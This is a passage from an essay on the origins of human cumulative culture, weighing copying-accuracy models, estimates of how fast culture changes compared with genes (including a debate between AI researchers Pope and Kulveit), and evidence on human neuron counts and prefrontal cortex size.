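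Boyd and colleagues have a more technical objection to that answer. Tooby and his collaborators assume that one person pays the cost of a discovery and everyone else then copies it cheaply, so that the whole population gains. Boyd and colleagues follow what happens as copying spreads by natural selection:

1. While copiers are rare, they usually copy someone who has studied the environment directly. They do as well as that person and save the effort, so copying spreads.
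2. As copiers become common, they increasingly copy other copiers, and the original discovery lies further back.
3. The environment changes meanwhile, or people move, so old information is more often wrong.
4. Copying stops spreading when its errors cancel out the effort it saves. The population is then no better off than one in which nobody copies.

Easy copying is therefore not enough to benefit the population. The population gains if people copy selectively, for example by studying a problem themselves when the evidence is clear and copying when it is not. It also gains if learners start from a design that others have already improved and make it slightly better. Pinker could add these conditions to his theory, since intelligent people can choose when to copy, but much of his explanation would then depend on how people learn from one another.

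The two theories also differ on what people pass on. In Pinker's theory, someone understands why a practice works and shares that understanding. Boyd and colleagues expect the practice to spread with or without an explanation. In Fiji, customary taboos keep pregnant and nursing women from eating several kinds of fish that can carry toxins. The women share the same taboos but give quite different reasons for them. This suggests that they learned the rule from one another without learning why it works, though it doesn't show how the rule began.

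### A model of brains and culture growing together

Perhaps neither know-how nor capable thinkers had to come first, if each needs the other. *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues, 2018) puts this idea into a mathematical model and a computer simulation. Henrich co-wrote the paper, so the model partly develops the copying account. It conflicts only with the strong form of that account, which attributes nearly all human capability to culture and holds that brains changed little.

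The model assumes that a bigger brain has drawbacks, because it uses more calories, makes birth harder, takes longer to develop and is harder to organise. It also assumes that a bigger brain can store and manage more useful knowledge, and that such knowledge helps its owner survive or have more offspring. An individual with a large brain and little useful knowledge to store in it is therefore worse off than one with a small brain.

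The simulation begins with 50 groups of ten individuals. Each individual inherits three traits from its one parent: its brain size, its tendency to learn from others instead of by itself, and its tendency to learn from adults other than the parent. It does not inherit knowledge. A young individual first learns either on its own or from its parent. It may then learn more during a longer juvenile period, on its own or by copying the more knowledgeable adults in its group. Some individuals move to other groups. Brain size and knowledge then determine who survives to have offspring, and groups with more knowledge can support more members. In the main runs, everyone starts by learning alone, so copying has to evolve.

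A simpler calculation than theirs shows how brain size and knowledge can push each other up. Suppose that each generation retains a fixed share of what its parents knew and discovers one new unit of knowledge. If it retains 60 per cent, knowledge levels off at 2.5 units, because the 40 per cent it loses then equals the one unit it gains. If it retains 95 per cent, knowledge could rise to 20 units. Suppose also that a brain holds 5 units. At 60 per cent retention, half of every brain is empty, so selection favours smaller brains. At 95 per cent, every brain fills up, and a child born with room for a sixth unit can use it. Larger brains then leave more knowledge for the next generation to copy, and the cycle continues until the disadvantages of a larger brain outweigh the benefits.

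In the full model, heavy reliance on social learning evolves only if copying is accurate compared with what individuals can discover for themselves. Learners also need access to many people who differ in how much they know, and the ability to tell who knows more. Larger brains evolve where knowledge brings a greater return, as in a rich environment. The human-like take-off occurs only under narrow conditions, which would help explain why it is so rare.

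Muthukrishna and colleagues also point out that social learners have a bootstrapping problem, since someone must discover the first knowledge before anyone can copy it. This partly supports Pinker's view, because even excellent copiers would have nothing to copy if their species had no talent for discovery.

Muthukrishna and colleagues argue that a species that depends on social learning needs accurate copying and a large stock of knowledge just to support the brains it already has. If it lost either one, selection would favour smaller brains. Human brains have shrunk slightly since the last ice age, which is hard to reconcile with this account because the total stock of knowledge grew enormously over that period. Specialisation may explain the shrinkage. Muthukrishna and colleagues expect that once brains can grow no further, people will divide knowledge among themselves, and a specialist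 may need to hold less of it than a forager did.

The model predicts that species with larger brains will also have larger groups, more social learning, more innovation and a longer juvenile period. In the older social brain hypothesis, life in large groups drives the evolution of larger brains, whereas in this model, groups grow because their members know how to get more food. The expected links appear in primates. One analysis, described in *The reach of gene–culture coevolution in animals* (2019), used records for 184 species.

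The model could have failed this test, but passing it is only weak evidence for the model, because Pinker cites similar evidence for his own theory. He notes that more intelligent species tend to have larger brains, larger groups and longer childhoods. The model also can't show whether brain architecture changed, because it represents a brain's size, complexity and organisation with a single number.

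*Runaway brain‐culture coevolution as a reason for larger brains* (Markov and Markov, 2020) reports a similar result from a different simulation. The simulated individuals start with no capacity to remember skills and rarely invent one. Some skills bring in more food for the whole group, while others help an individual take a larger share of it. Brains and culture were more likely to enter a runaway cycle when both kinds of skill existed. Brains grew further when social learning itself took up brain space but could transmit complicated skills easily, which Markov and Markov think is true of language. Competition between groups also helped to remove wasteful rituals, which selection among individuals could not do.

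Markov and Markov describe an earlier model in which a long quiet phase came before what Gavrilets and Vose, who built it, called a "cognitive explosion". So a feedback process can look as sudden as Yudkowsky's cascade without a sudden change in any gene. Agreement between simulations makes the process more credible, but simulations show only what could have happened, and researchers chose the costs and benefits used in them.

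### Teaching and language

The biologist Kevin Laland gives a more specific account of the same feedback in the World Economic Forum's *This is the impact that culture has had on our evolution* (2017). Many animals copy, but copying helps them only when it is accurate and efficient, so selection should favour brains that copy better. Small gains in accuracy then greatly increase how many practices a population can keep and how long it can keep them.

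Teaching is rare in other animals, and it does not evolve easily in mathematical models. Laland reports that cumulative culture makes it easier for teaching to evolve. A young animal that can learn to crack nuts alone, for example, gains little from a teacher, whereas a child may never learn to make a poisoned arrow without help. As practices became harder to learn alone, teaching became more useful, and it allowed still harder practices to survive.

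Laland thinks language first evolved to make teaching easier and more accurate, and to extend it to more subjects. Pinker also says that language spreads know-how, but he emphasises the exchange of favours between non-relatives, while Laland starts with people teaching their relatives. Parents gain from helping their children even if the children give nothing back, so Laland's version doesn't have to explain what these teachers get in return. Laland dates the feedback between culture and genes to at least 2.5 million years ago, but this doesn't show when language began, because language left no direct trace that early.

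In *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture*, Zwirner and Thornton (2015) had people make baskets and found that designs could improve without teaching, though teaching helped. Participants could infer a good deal about how to make a basket by studying a finished one and reasoning about cause and effect. The earliest human tools may have been simple enough to learn this way. If so, teaching became essential only later, when people could no longer work out how to make an object by studying it. This is compatible with Laland's feedback, but it makes teaching an unlikely first step.

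### What living people can tell us about the beginning

Much of this evidence comes from traits of living people, such as how well children copy, which genes affect speech and which part of the brain responds to tools. Jan Kulveit, a researcher in AI alignment, warns that such traits tell us little about what started the process. For something like ten thousand generations, genetic evolution has strengthened abilities that were useful in a world culture had already changed. Children today absorb far more from adults than young chimpanzees do, but that may be a result of living with a rich culture, and early humans may have had no such advantage over other apes.

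Kulveit compares this with dogs. Human breeding made chihuahuas more loyal and less dangerous than wolves, so their loyalty doesn't show that their wild ancestors were unusually loyal. Similarly, early humans may already have copied well enough to get started before some other change, such as fire or symbolic communication, made it worthwhile to learn more from others.

*The origins of human cumulative culture* (2022) similarly argues that teaching, shared goals and the ability to understand other minds evolved because foragers already depended on passing culture on. Researchers often describe these traits as causes of human culture instead.

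Kulveit's warning applies equally to Tomasello's argument from children's understanding of other people and Osiurak and Reynaud's argument from area PF. The theory that brains and culture grew together is less vulnerable to it, because in that theory each trait is both a cause and an effect. But that theory also needs a first step, and dated tools and skulls are better evidence of that step than the abilities of people today.

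### Where the predictions differ

Here "the copying account" means its strong form.

- Understanding: If better minds were the cause, technology should stop improving when nobody understands it even roughly. The copying account expects improvement to continue as long as people can tell which versions work. If brains and culture grew together, improvement should be possible either way, but faster when people also understand more.
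- Order of events: The better-minds theory expects signs of more powerful reasoning before practices begin to accumulate. The copying account expects accumulation to begin without a major change in the brain. Growth together predicts that brain size and the complexity of tools rose in step over a long period.
- Brain architecture: Yudkowsky's version of the better-minds theory requires many changes in design. The copying account expects a brain with much the same parts and connections as those of other primates. Growth together requires larger or more capable brains, but is compatible with new wiring or with none.
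- Isolation: If individual intelligence is the main cause, small groups that lose a useful tool should often reinvent it. The copying account expects many such losses to last until outsiders bring the tool back. Growth together adds that if a population lost much of its knowledge for many generations, its brains should shrink.

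## How accurate copying lets culture search faster than genes

The three theories differ on what started human culture, but in all of them practices eventually changed faster than genes could. People can test a new idea within a lifetime, pass it to anyone, choose whom to copy and combine what they learn from many sources. Genetic inheritance is weaker in all these respects but far more accurate, and the accuracy of copying largely determines whether practices build up or keep disappearing.

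### Where the speed comes from

Suppose a hunter's arrowheads keep working loose. He can try sinew, bark fibre and resin in one season, then keep the binding that holds. A gene variant is tested only once in each carrier, and the test takes a lifetime. Mutations also arise regardless of need, whereas the hunter tries materials he has some reason to think will work.

His discovery helps later generations only if they can start from it. *Why Culture is Common, but Cultural Evolution is Rare* (Boyd and Richerson, 1996) explains this with early stone tools. Suppose one hominin finds out how to strike sharp flakes from a stone. Companions who stay close to her spend time near the right stones, and some of them discover flaking for themselves. Biologists call this local enhancement, and it can keep a tradition going for generations. But if she finds a better way to strike, the improvement is lost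 when she dies, because the others each have to work out flaking on their own. Companions who can learn the method by watching begin with her improved version and may add to it.

Practices also spread to people other than the inventor's children. A rough calculation shows how much difference this makes. Suppose one person in a thousand carries a gene variant that gives carriers 10 per cent more surviving children. In a simple model, the variant takes about 72 generations, or more than 1,400 years, to reach half the population. Now suppose one person in a thousand knows a better way to bind an arrowhead, and everyone who knows it teaches one new person a year. Half the population will know it after about nine years.

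Learners can also choose whom to copy. A young hunter can watch the best archer in the camp, whereas a child gets its genes from parents it did not choose and is no more likely to inherit their useful variants than their harmful ones.

Cox and Adams (2026), in *A Neural Network model of Cultural Evolution*, show how much can depend on the choice of whom to copy. They simulated 100 learners, each a single artificial neuron, facing a problem with two solutions, one easy to find and the other harder but supposedly more useful. The learners spent about half their time learning alone and half learning from another learner picked at random. When 99 started at the easy solution and one at the harder one, all 100 ended up at the easy solution. Cox and Adams then made learners respond more strongly to those closer to the harder solution, and the 99 moved to it. The program supplied this judgement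 of quality, so the result shows what good choices can achieve but not how real learners make them.

Finally, people can combine practices more freely than parents can combine genes. Sexual reproduction gives each child a random half of each parent's genes, and a good combination may break up in the next generation. A learner who combines features of two people's bows can teach the whole design to anyone. Species as different as seals and cod cannot interbreed to combine their traits, but ideas can cross between crafts and peoples, as when Jens Reimer put a ship's rudder on a kayak.

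Genes are copied far more accurately than human learners copy one another. *On Modeling Cognition and Culture* (Henrich and Boyd, 2002) puts the mutation rate at about one in a million, low enough for even a tiny benefit to build up over millions of years.

### How accurate copying has to be

If each person who learns a practice later teaches it to just one other person, and each copy succeeds with probability p, the chain has a 1 − p chance of breaking at each step. It therefore lasts about 1/(1 − p) steps on average. At 20 years a generation, the practice lasts about 200 years (10 steps) with 90 per cent accuracy, 400 years (20 steps) with 95 per cent, and 2,000 years (100 steps) with 99 per cent.

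The chain also has to last until someone improves the practice. If an improvement comes once in 50 generations, a chain with 90 per cent accuracy per generation has about a 0.5 per cent chance of surviving that long, compared with about 60 per cent for a chain with 99 per cent accuracy.

Most experts have more than one learner. If an expert has n learners and each succeeds with probability p, the expert produces n × p new experts on average, and the practice can persist when this number exceeds 1. Five learners who each have a 25 per cent chance of success yield 1.25 new experts on average, so having many learners can offset poor copying. This can happen even in a population that isn't growing, because a learner who fails with one expert can try another. A practice that few people know can still die out by chance. With two learners per expert and 60 per cent accuracy, n × p is 1.2, but a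 practice known to a single expert has a 44 per cent chance of dying out. If five experts know it at the start, the chance falls below 2 per cent.

Extra learners help less with complicated practices, because p falls as the number of steps rises. Any wrong step will spoil the arrow poison, for example. With five learners per expert and 90 per cent accuracy at each step, n × p stays above 1 only if the recipe has 15 steps or fewer. At 95 per cent the limit is 31 steps, and at 99 per cent it is 160. Doubling the number of learners at 90 per cent accuracy raises the limit only to 21. These limits are too strict, because real learners can often notice a mistake and try again, but they show why accuracy matters more as practices grow longer.

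*Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture* (Lewis and Laland, 2012) explored the same question with a simulation. The simulated group gained practices by inventing, modifying or combining them, and lost practices when copying failed. Copying accuracy had the greatest influence on whether culture accumulated.

A group can only modify or combine practices it already has. Suppose it keeps a fraction p of its practices each generation, and each practice gives rise to r new ones on average. The stock grows when p + r exceeds 1. To replace its losses, a group that copies with 90 per cent accuracy needs one new practice for every ten it has, while a group at 99 per cent needs only one for every hundred. A small gain in accuracy can therefore turn a static culture into a growing one, even if the group becomes no more inventive.

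This is the copying account in its simplest form, but the same formula is also consistent with the better-minds theory. At 90 per cent accuracy, a group that doubles its inventiveness from 6 new practices per hundred to 12 also starts to gain practices faster than it loses them. By this formula, either change could have been enough, so only evidence about real hominins can show which one occurred.

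Accuracy depends on culture as well as biology, so a growing culture can improve the copying that its growth depends on. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* lists ways this has happened, such as simplifying the steps of a task, discovering general principles and teaching. In many hunter-gatherer societies, children learn mainly by watching, perhaps while an adult slows the action down. Many pastoralist societies use more explicit instruction, and compulsory schooling followed the Industrial Revolution.

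### When inaccurate copying is enough

The anthropologists Dan Sperber, Scott Atran and Pascal Boyer doubted that people copy ideas the way cells copy genes. A learner sees only behaviour and has to infer the idea behind it. Each person reconstructs the idea a little differently, and some versions come to mind more easily than others. The three concluded that copying is too inaccurate for selection among practices to produce stable traditions or steady improvement.

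Henrich and Boyd accepted all of these premises for the sake of argument and showed that the conclusion does not follow. In their first model, people's biases pull every idea towards one of two versions. Illinois farm contracts may be an example, since nearly all of them give the landowner either half or two-thirds of the crop. A learner who slightly misunderstands a half share still ends up with a half share, as if the error had been rounded off, so the ideas behave almost like distinct genes. A weak tendency to copy successful people then determines which version takes over, even when the biases are ten times as strong as that tendency.

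In Henrich and Boyd's second model, learners correct errors by watching many people. Suppose there are two ways to attach feathers to an arrow, and an observer mistakes one for the other 20 per cent of the time. If each learner watched only one person, a community that began with a single method would approach an even mixture within a few generations. If each learner instead watches ten people and adopts the method that seems most common, only about 2 per cent get it wrong in a community where everyone uses the same method. Henrich and Boyd show that larger samples can correct for even higher error rates.

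Following the majority would also keep a new and better method from spreading, since every new method starts out rare. Henrich and Boyd therefore add a preference for copying successful people. A method that makes its users twice as successful then spreads, despite copying errors and the tendency to follow the majority.

In the third model, every learner tries to copy the most skilled person and usually does worse. Let α be the typical shortfall in skill, β the spread of results among learners, and N the number of learners. Average skill changes each generation by

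−α + β(0.577 + ln N).

Skill rises when a group is large enough that some learner, by luck or a fortunate mistake, will probably do better than the person they all copy. The next learners then copy that learner. Errors that learners share (α) hold skill back, while differences between their errors (β) help by producing more variants to choose from. For skill to rise, the group needs about 12 learners if α is three times β, 84 if it is five times β, and more than 600 if it is seven times β. This dependence on group size also suggests why small groups might lose technologies.

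Each of these models compensates for individuals' inaccurate copying in a different way, through a few easily remembered options, many people to watch, or a large pool of learners with an obvious expert. A ten-step poison recipe known to two elders in a small band has none of these safeguards. The third model also assumes that somebody can always surpass the expert by luck, which is plausible for arrow length but much less plausible for a long recipe in which most changes do harm. Inaccurate copying may therefore have been enough to start accumulation in simple crafts, with accurate copying becoming essential as crafts grew more complicated.

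### Why so few species copy accurately

If copying is so useful, we might expect more animals to do it well. In 1988 the anthropologist Alan Rogers published a model in which copying spreads through a population without making it any better off. Boyd and colleagues use the same logic when they object to Tooby and his collaborators that copiers end up copying one another's outdated behaviour.

*Model 18*, an online tutorial by Alex Mesoudi, works through the result with numbers. Fitness here measures how many offspring an individual can expect, and everyone starts at 1. Individuals who learn alone find the right behaviour half the time. The right behaviour adds 1 to fitness and the effort of learning subtracts 0.2, so their average is 1.3. Copiers avoid that effort by copying a random member of the previous generation, but on average once every ten generations the environment changes and makes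 all the old behaviour wrong. Copiers increase until they make up about 83 per cent of the population, and average fitness is then still 1.3, the same as if nobody copied.

Magnus Enquist and colleagues proposed a solution in 2007. Their "critical" learners copy first, and learn for themselves only if what they copied does not work. With the same numbers, a population of critical learners has an average fitness of about 1.87, because individuals lose fitness to learning only when copying fails, and the right answers build up while conditions stay the same. But critical learners have to recognise when a practice has failed. The mother who shortened the preparation of bitter manioc could not have done so, because the harm took years to appear.

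Boyd and Richerson's models identify a further obstacle for complex skills. They assume that learning by observation needs a special mental capacity, which carries a cost of its own whether or not there is anything worth copying. Let δ be the chance that an individual discovers a skill alone, γ the chance that the environment changes in a generation, and D the benefit of the skill. If copying and learning alone take the same effort, and each copier observes one person, the first copiers gain

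δ(1 − γ)(1 − δ)D.

Copiers benefit only if the person they watch has discovered the skill, the skill still works, and they would not have discovered it on their own. Once everyone copies, the skill becomes more common in the population, and the gain from copying becomes the initial gain divided by γ + (1 − γ)δ.

If the skill is so hard that only 5 per cent of individuals discover it alone, and the environment changes in 1 per cent of generations, the capacity to copy is worth about 5 per cent of D when copiers are rare and 79 per cent when they are common. If the capacity also had a disadvantage equal to 10 per cent of D, it would die out where copiers are rare but persist where they are common. The first copiers gain most from skills that about half of individuals discover alone, and these skills don't need a long history of copying.

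Their second model, in which behaviour can improve beyond what anyone could learn in one lifetime, gives a similar result. The first imitators can copy only one lifetime's improvements, while later ones inherit those of many generations. Boyd and Richerson call the gap between these situations an "adaptive valley". Natural selection cannot favour a capacity for benefits that arrive many generations later, so they suggest that the capacity first evolved for another purpose. For example, understanding others' goals could have helped hominins predict one another's behaviour before it helped them imitate. Local enhancement has no such valley, because it only makes individuals more likely to learn what they can learn alone. This would explain why simple traditions are common among animals and cumulative culture is rare.

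The simulation by Muthukrishna and colleagues has a similar barrier. When social learning was already widespread at the start, large brains and heavy reliance on copying evolved under many conditions once copying accuracy exceeded about 85 per cent. When nearly everyone started out learning alone, which is more realistic, accuracy had to be close to 100 per cent. The researchers warn that they may have exaggerated this difference by choosing assumptions that make it hard for social learning to evolve.

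*The evolution of high-fidelity social learning* (Montrey and Shultz, 2020) describes how accurate copying could spread before culture accumulates. In the model, accurate copying loses none of the population's knowledge, so it can spread as soon as it takes less effort than learning alone. Inaccurate copying has to save more effort to make up for the knowledge it loses.

Inaccurate copying evolves most easily when learning alone greatly lowers fitness and individuals do little of it. Accurate copying does best when learning alone lowers fitness less than half as much, because individuals then discover more that is worth copying. It also needs practices with many parts, because a brain that can copy accurately lowers fitness by the same amount however much its owner copies. Montrey and Shultz suggest that early stone tools may already have been complex enough, perhaps because larger brains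 could handle longer sequences of actions.

If so, improved individual minds helped make accurate copying worthwhile, roughly as Pinker's theory would predict. But the model depends on how much of a burden learning and copying were for early hominins, which no one can measure directly. It shows that hominins could have crossed the valley without a lucky side effect, but not how they actually crossed it.

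### How much faster than genes

The AI researcher Quintin Pope offers a striking figure for the speed of culture. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that human history is a poor guide to whether AI will make a sudden jump in capability, and part of his case is an estimate of how much faster people learn than species evolve:

1. A brain makes at least two updates a second, meaning small changes in response to experience.
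2. A generation lasts 20 years, so one person's brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in that time.
3. Genetic evolution makes one update per generation, when some individuals leave more offspring than others.
4. If only one part in 10,000 of what people learn enters the lasting store of culture, that still leaves about 120,000 updates per generation. Culture therefore advances roughly 100,000 times faster than genes.

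The arithmetic is right, but the estimate rests on a doubtful assumption that half a second of one person's experience is equal to a generation of natural selection across a whole population. Selection can change the frequency of many gene variants at once, while a brain update may record only where someone put down a cup. Pope thinks a brain update probably accumulates information better than a genetic one, but gives no measurement of either.

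The share that survives is also an assumption, and the estimate is proportional to it. If one part in a million survives, culture is about 1,200 times faster, and if one part in a billion survives, the two are about equal. Much of what people learn, such as how to walk or recognise a relative's face, adds nothing to the common store because every child learns it again, so the estimate could be far too high. It could also be far too low, because it counts only one person's brain and a population has many.

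The archaeologist Charles Perreault measured something more limited in *The Pace of Cultural Evolution* (2012), comparing 573 rates of change in artefacts with 503 rates of change in animals' bodies. The artefacts included arrowheads, pots, clay pipes and houses, mostly from North America, and he used only simple dimensions such as length and thickness.

Such rates depend heavily on the period over which researchers measure them. A bird's beak that grows over several wet years and shrinks over several dry ones changes rapidly from year to year but hardly at all over a century. Technology has the same pattern, so recent change can look faster partly because archaeologists can date it at shorter intervals. Perreault therefore compared artefacts and animals over equal periods. Over one year, artefacts typically changed 1.5 times as fast as animals. Over 1,000 years they changed 5.7 times as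 fast, with a typical artefact's dimension changing by about 42 per cent and a typical animal's by about 6 per cent.

Many of the animals are short-lived and pass through dozens of generations while humans pass through one or two, so counting change per generation gives a fairer idea of how fast human genes might change. By that measure, Perreault's results imply that artefacts change about 35 to 42 times as fast as animals over periods from one year to 1,000 years. He left fossils out of this analysis because their generation times are uncertain.

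These figures are thousands of times smaller than Pope's, but they don't refute his estimate, because the width of an arrowhead doesn't measure everything its maker knew. Perreault's sample also misses some of the fastest cultural changes. When one style of pot suddenly replaces another, archaeologists often cannot tell whether the local potters changed their methods or new people moved in, so such cases tend to be left out of the data. Measurements of length also don't capture the switch from spears to bows. Some of the changes he did measure were probably due to fashion or chance, which ra
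ise the measured rate of cultural change without making anyone more capable.

Still, Perreault's figures come from measurements, and they support the claim that culture changes faster than genes, but not that it changes 100,000 times faster. The copying account may not need so large a factor. If culture changes 40 times as fast per generation, it can do in 150,000 years what would take genes 6 million. That would answer Tomasello's worry about time if complex skills change as fast as pots and arrowheads do, but we can't tell from these data whether they do.

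Accurate copying preserves a good method, but it only speeds up the search if somebody also tries something new. People in northern Asia made much the same small stone blades for more than 3,000 years, and Japanese smiths have made swords by essentially the same steps for nearly 700 years.

### Whether other animals had the same opportunity

Pope explains human history by contrasting humans with other animals. He writes that in other species death wipes out everything an individual has learned, so only genes carry information forward. Human culture removed this bottleneck, so the brain's learning, which is much faster than genetic evolution, could accumulate across generations.

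Kulveit objects that many animals also pass on what they have learned. Young birds and mammals learn from their parents where to find food and what to avoid. Beavers inherit dams that earlier generations built. Monkeys have mirror neurons, which respond both when a monkey performs an action and when it sees another do the same, and Kulveit thinks these could support a great deal of imitation. If passing on learned information were enough to cause such rapid progress, other species should have progressed as quickly.

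Pope replied that these other channels are saturated, meaning they already carry about as much as they can. A young animal that learns its mother's feeding places starts life ahead of one that learns nothing from her, but each later generation starts with about the same advantage. So genes still set the pace of long-term change in such animals. In humans, each generation can pass on more than it received, so the advantage keeps growing.

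This reply corrects the overstatement in the original essay and fits the distinction between simple traditions and cumulative culture, but it does not explain why the other channels did not come to carry more. Kulveit doubts that they had reached capacity and thinks a monkey's brain could probably take in much more from its parents than it does. Animals may pass on little because learning more would not have been useful enough to justify the effort. If so, what there was to learn may have become more valuable for human ancestors. Pope answered that the essay was never meant to explain why humans in particular escaped the limit, and that a large gap between the speed of learning and the speed of genetic change was necessary for rapid progress but not sufficient.

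But if the gap in speed existed in every species with a capable brain, it cannot by itself explain why only one of them built cities. Kulveit compares the beginning of human culture to a virus whose reproduction number, the average number of people each patient infects, rises from just below 1 to just above it. For a practice, the equivalent number is n × p, which could have passed 1 because hominins copied more accurately, because each expert had more learners, or because there was finally something worth learning.

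## How the human brain differs from other primate brains

Practices could have begun to accumulate without a new kind of brain, and supporters of the copying account often add that the human brain did in fact change little. That claim has three versions:

- No new major parts: the human brain has the same main divisions and kinds of cells as other primate brains.
- No reorganisation: those parts also have the sizes and connections one would expect in a primate brain enlarged to human size.
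- No functionally important change: whatever did change made little difference to what one person's brain can do.

Evidence for one version may say nothing about another. Moving a wire in a radio adds no parts, but it can silence the radio.

### Size and the number of neurons

The claim of "little change" is false if it refers to size. *Enlargement of the human prefrontal cortex and brain mentalizing network* (Amano, Tanabe and Ogihara, 2025) reports average brain volumes, measured from scans, of 1,245 cubic centimetres in ten people, 351 in ten chimpanzees and 80 in ten Japanese macaques. A human brain is therefore about three and a half times as large as a chimpanzee's. It could still be a larger brain of the same kind, and one way to test this is to count its cells.

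For decades textbooks said that the human brain had 100 billion neurons and ten times as many supporting cells. In 2007 the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and a colleague surveyed senior researchers informally, and none of them could name the source of these figures. Herculano-Houzel (2009), in *The Human Brain in Numbers*, describes results from a new counting method, the isotropic fractionator:

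1. Researchers divide the brain into regions, such as the cerebral cortex (the folded outer layer) and the cerebellum (the smaller structure at the back).
2. They break up each region's tissue until the cells burst and only the nuclei remain whole, floating in liquid. Each cell has one nucleus.
3. They stir the liquid until the nuclei are evenly spread, count the nuclei in small samples under a microscope, and scale up to the whole volume.
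4. They stain the nuclei for a protein that most neurons have and other cells lack. This gives the share that are neurons.

The method works even though neurons are packed more densely in some parts of the brain than in others. In the brains of four men, it gave an average of 86 billion neurons and 85 billion other cells per brain.

Herculano-Houzel's team also counted cells in other mammals and found that brain size scales differently with neuron number in rodents and primates. A rodent brain with ten times as many neurons as another is about 35 times as large, because its neurons are also bigger. A primate brain with ten times as many neurons is only 11 times as large. A capuchin monkey therefore has 3.7 billion neurons in a 52-gram brain, while a capybara, a giant rodent, has 1.6 billion in a 75-gram brain. By these scaling rules, a rodent brain of human size would have 12 billion neurons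 and a primate brain 93 billion. The human figure of 86 billion is only 7 per cent below the primate prediction, which is why Herculano-Houzel calls the human brain a scaled-up primate brain.

The scaling rule is less accurate for individual parts of the brain. It predicts 25 billion neurons in the cortex, but the count was 16 billion. Herculano-Houzel calls this "slightly below expectations", though it is more than a third below the prediction. The cerebellum had 69 billion neurons, compared with a predicted 61 billion. These differences weaken the rule, but they don't support the idea that humans have unusually many cortical neurons for their brain size.

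The widely cited total of 86 billion neurons is also uncertain. It comes from four men's brains, and Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, calculates that this sample can only place the average for men between 73 and 99 billion. Another laboratory used the same method on the brains of five women aged 71 to 84 and found 62 to 72 billion. Nobody knows how much of the difference comes from age, brain weight or laboratory technique. Among the women, the lightest brain had about 72 billion neurons and the heaviest 63 billion. The women's average was 67 billion, 17 per cent below the figure of about 81 billion that the primate rule predicts for brains of their average weight. The human brain roughly fits the rule, but researchers have counted too few brains to tell how closely.

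Even the lowest of these counts is more than twice the estimate for a chimpanzee. Herculano-Houzel's chapter in *In the Light of Evolution* (2013) gives 28 billion neurons for chimpanzees and 33 billion for gorillas, though these are predictions from brain size, not full counts. A roughly threefold increase is large, whether or not it follows a rule. Each billion neurons uses about 6 kilocalories a day, so the 60 billion that modern humans have gained since an ancestor with an orangutan-sized brain need about 360 more kilocalories a day. Selection would be unlikely to maintain an organ that uses this much energy unless the extra neurons were useful.

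We can't tell from the number of extra neurons in the human brain what they were useful for. Gorillas have roughly three times as many neurons as baboons, just as humans have roughly three times as many as gorillas, yet gorillas did not spread across the world or build cities. Herculano-Houzel suggests that the benefit of extra neurons may grow faster than their number, because each can combine with many others, or that it may appear only above some threshold. No measurement yet shows either. Another possible explanation, from the copying account, is that a threefold increase had a much larger effect in a species that was accumulating practices worth storing.

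Where the neurons are also matters. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, counted 257 billion neurons in an African elephant, three times the human average. But 251 billion of them were in the cerebellum, leaving about 6 billion in the rest of the brain, far fewer than in the human cortex alone.

### The dispute over the prefrontal cortex

Most of the argument about reorganisation concerns the prefrontal cortex, the part of the frontal lobe in front of the areas that control movement. People rely on it to plan, make decisions and regulate their behaviour. If it were much larger than expected for a primate brain of human size, that would suggest selection had favoured these abilities in particular, as the better-minds theory might predict.

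Several teams found nothing unusual about the relative size of the human frontal cortex. In *Humans and great apes share a large frontal cortex* (2002), Katerina Semendeferi and colleagues reported that it is not disproportionately large compared with that of the great apes. According to Scientific American's *Brain Study Casts Doubt on Theory of How Human Intelligence Evolved*, they scanned 10 people, 15 great apes, 4 lesser apes and 5 monkeys, the largest sample up to then. Barton and Venditti analysed five sets of data in *Human frontal lobes are not relatively large* (2013) and reached the same conclusion. They also found that the relative size of the frontal cortex changed at an unremarkable rate on the human branch of the primate family tree, and faster on some other branches. In *No relative expansion of the number of prefrontal neurons* (2016), Mariana Gabi and colleagues counted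 neurons and found that about 8 per cent of cortical neurons are prefrontal in both humans and other primates.

*Exceptional Evolutionary Expansion of Prefrontal Cortex in Great Apes and Humans* (Smaers, Gómez-Robles and colleagues, 2017) reaches the opposite conclusion. In its analysis, great apes have more prefrontal cortex than the trend in other primates predicts, and humans have even more. It dates the great apes' departure from that trend to between 19 and 15 million years ago, long before the human and chimpanzee lines split. *Quantitative assessment of prefrontal cortex in humans relative to nonhuman primates* (Donahue, Glasser and colleagues, 2018) compared scans of 60 people, 29 chimpanzees and 19 macaques and also found that the human prefrontal cortex is disproportionately large.

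The disagreement is partly about where the prefrontal cortex ends. Semendeferi's team measured the whole frontal lobe, including areas that control movement. Gabi's team measured everything in front of the corpus callosum, the thick band of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. This landmark is easy to find, but the prefrontal cortex extends farther behind it in humans than in apes, so the method misses more of the human prefrontal cortex. Donahue and colleagues set their boundaries mainly by how cells are arranged, as the anatomist Korbinian Brodmann had done a century earlier. The review *The prefrontal cortex* gives Brodmann's figures.

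The table shows how much the result depends on the boundary and on whether grey or white matter is measured. Grey matter contains the bodies of neurons, and white matter contains the long fibres that connect them.

| Prefrontal share of the total | Human | Chimpanzee | Macaque | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cortical surface, Brodmann's boundaries | 29% | 17% | 11.5% | *The prefrontal cortex* |
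| Grey matter, boundaries from cell arrangement | 21% | 17% | 13% | Donahue and colleagues |
| Grey matter in front of the corpus callosum | 15% | 14% | 10% | Donahue and colleagues |
| Cortical neurons in front of the corpus callosum | 8% | – | 7% | Gabi and colleagues |
| White matter in front of the corpus callosum | 12% | 7% | 5% | Donahue and colleagues |

The choice of baseline matters as much. Barton and Venditti compared the frontal lobes with other brain structures, many of which had also grown. Smaers and colleagues preferred to compare the prefrontal cortex with areas such as the primary visual cortex, where signals from the eyes first reach the cortex. They argue that information passes from sensory areas through association areas, which combine it, to the prefrontal cortex, so a fair comparison should follow this order. In Donahue's scans, the human prefrontal cortex is 4.5 times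 the size of a chimpanzee's, and the primary visual cortex is 1.9 times the size. This difference could arise because the prefrontal cortex grew unusually large or because it grew normally and the visual cortex lagged behind. When Smaers and colleagues compared the prefrontal cortex with the rest of the cortex instead, the difference in grey matter was clear in Brodmann's small data set but fell just short of statistical significance in their own.

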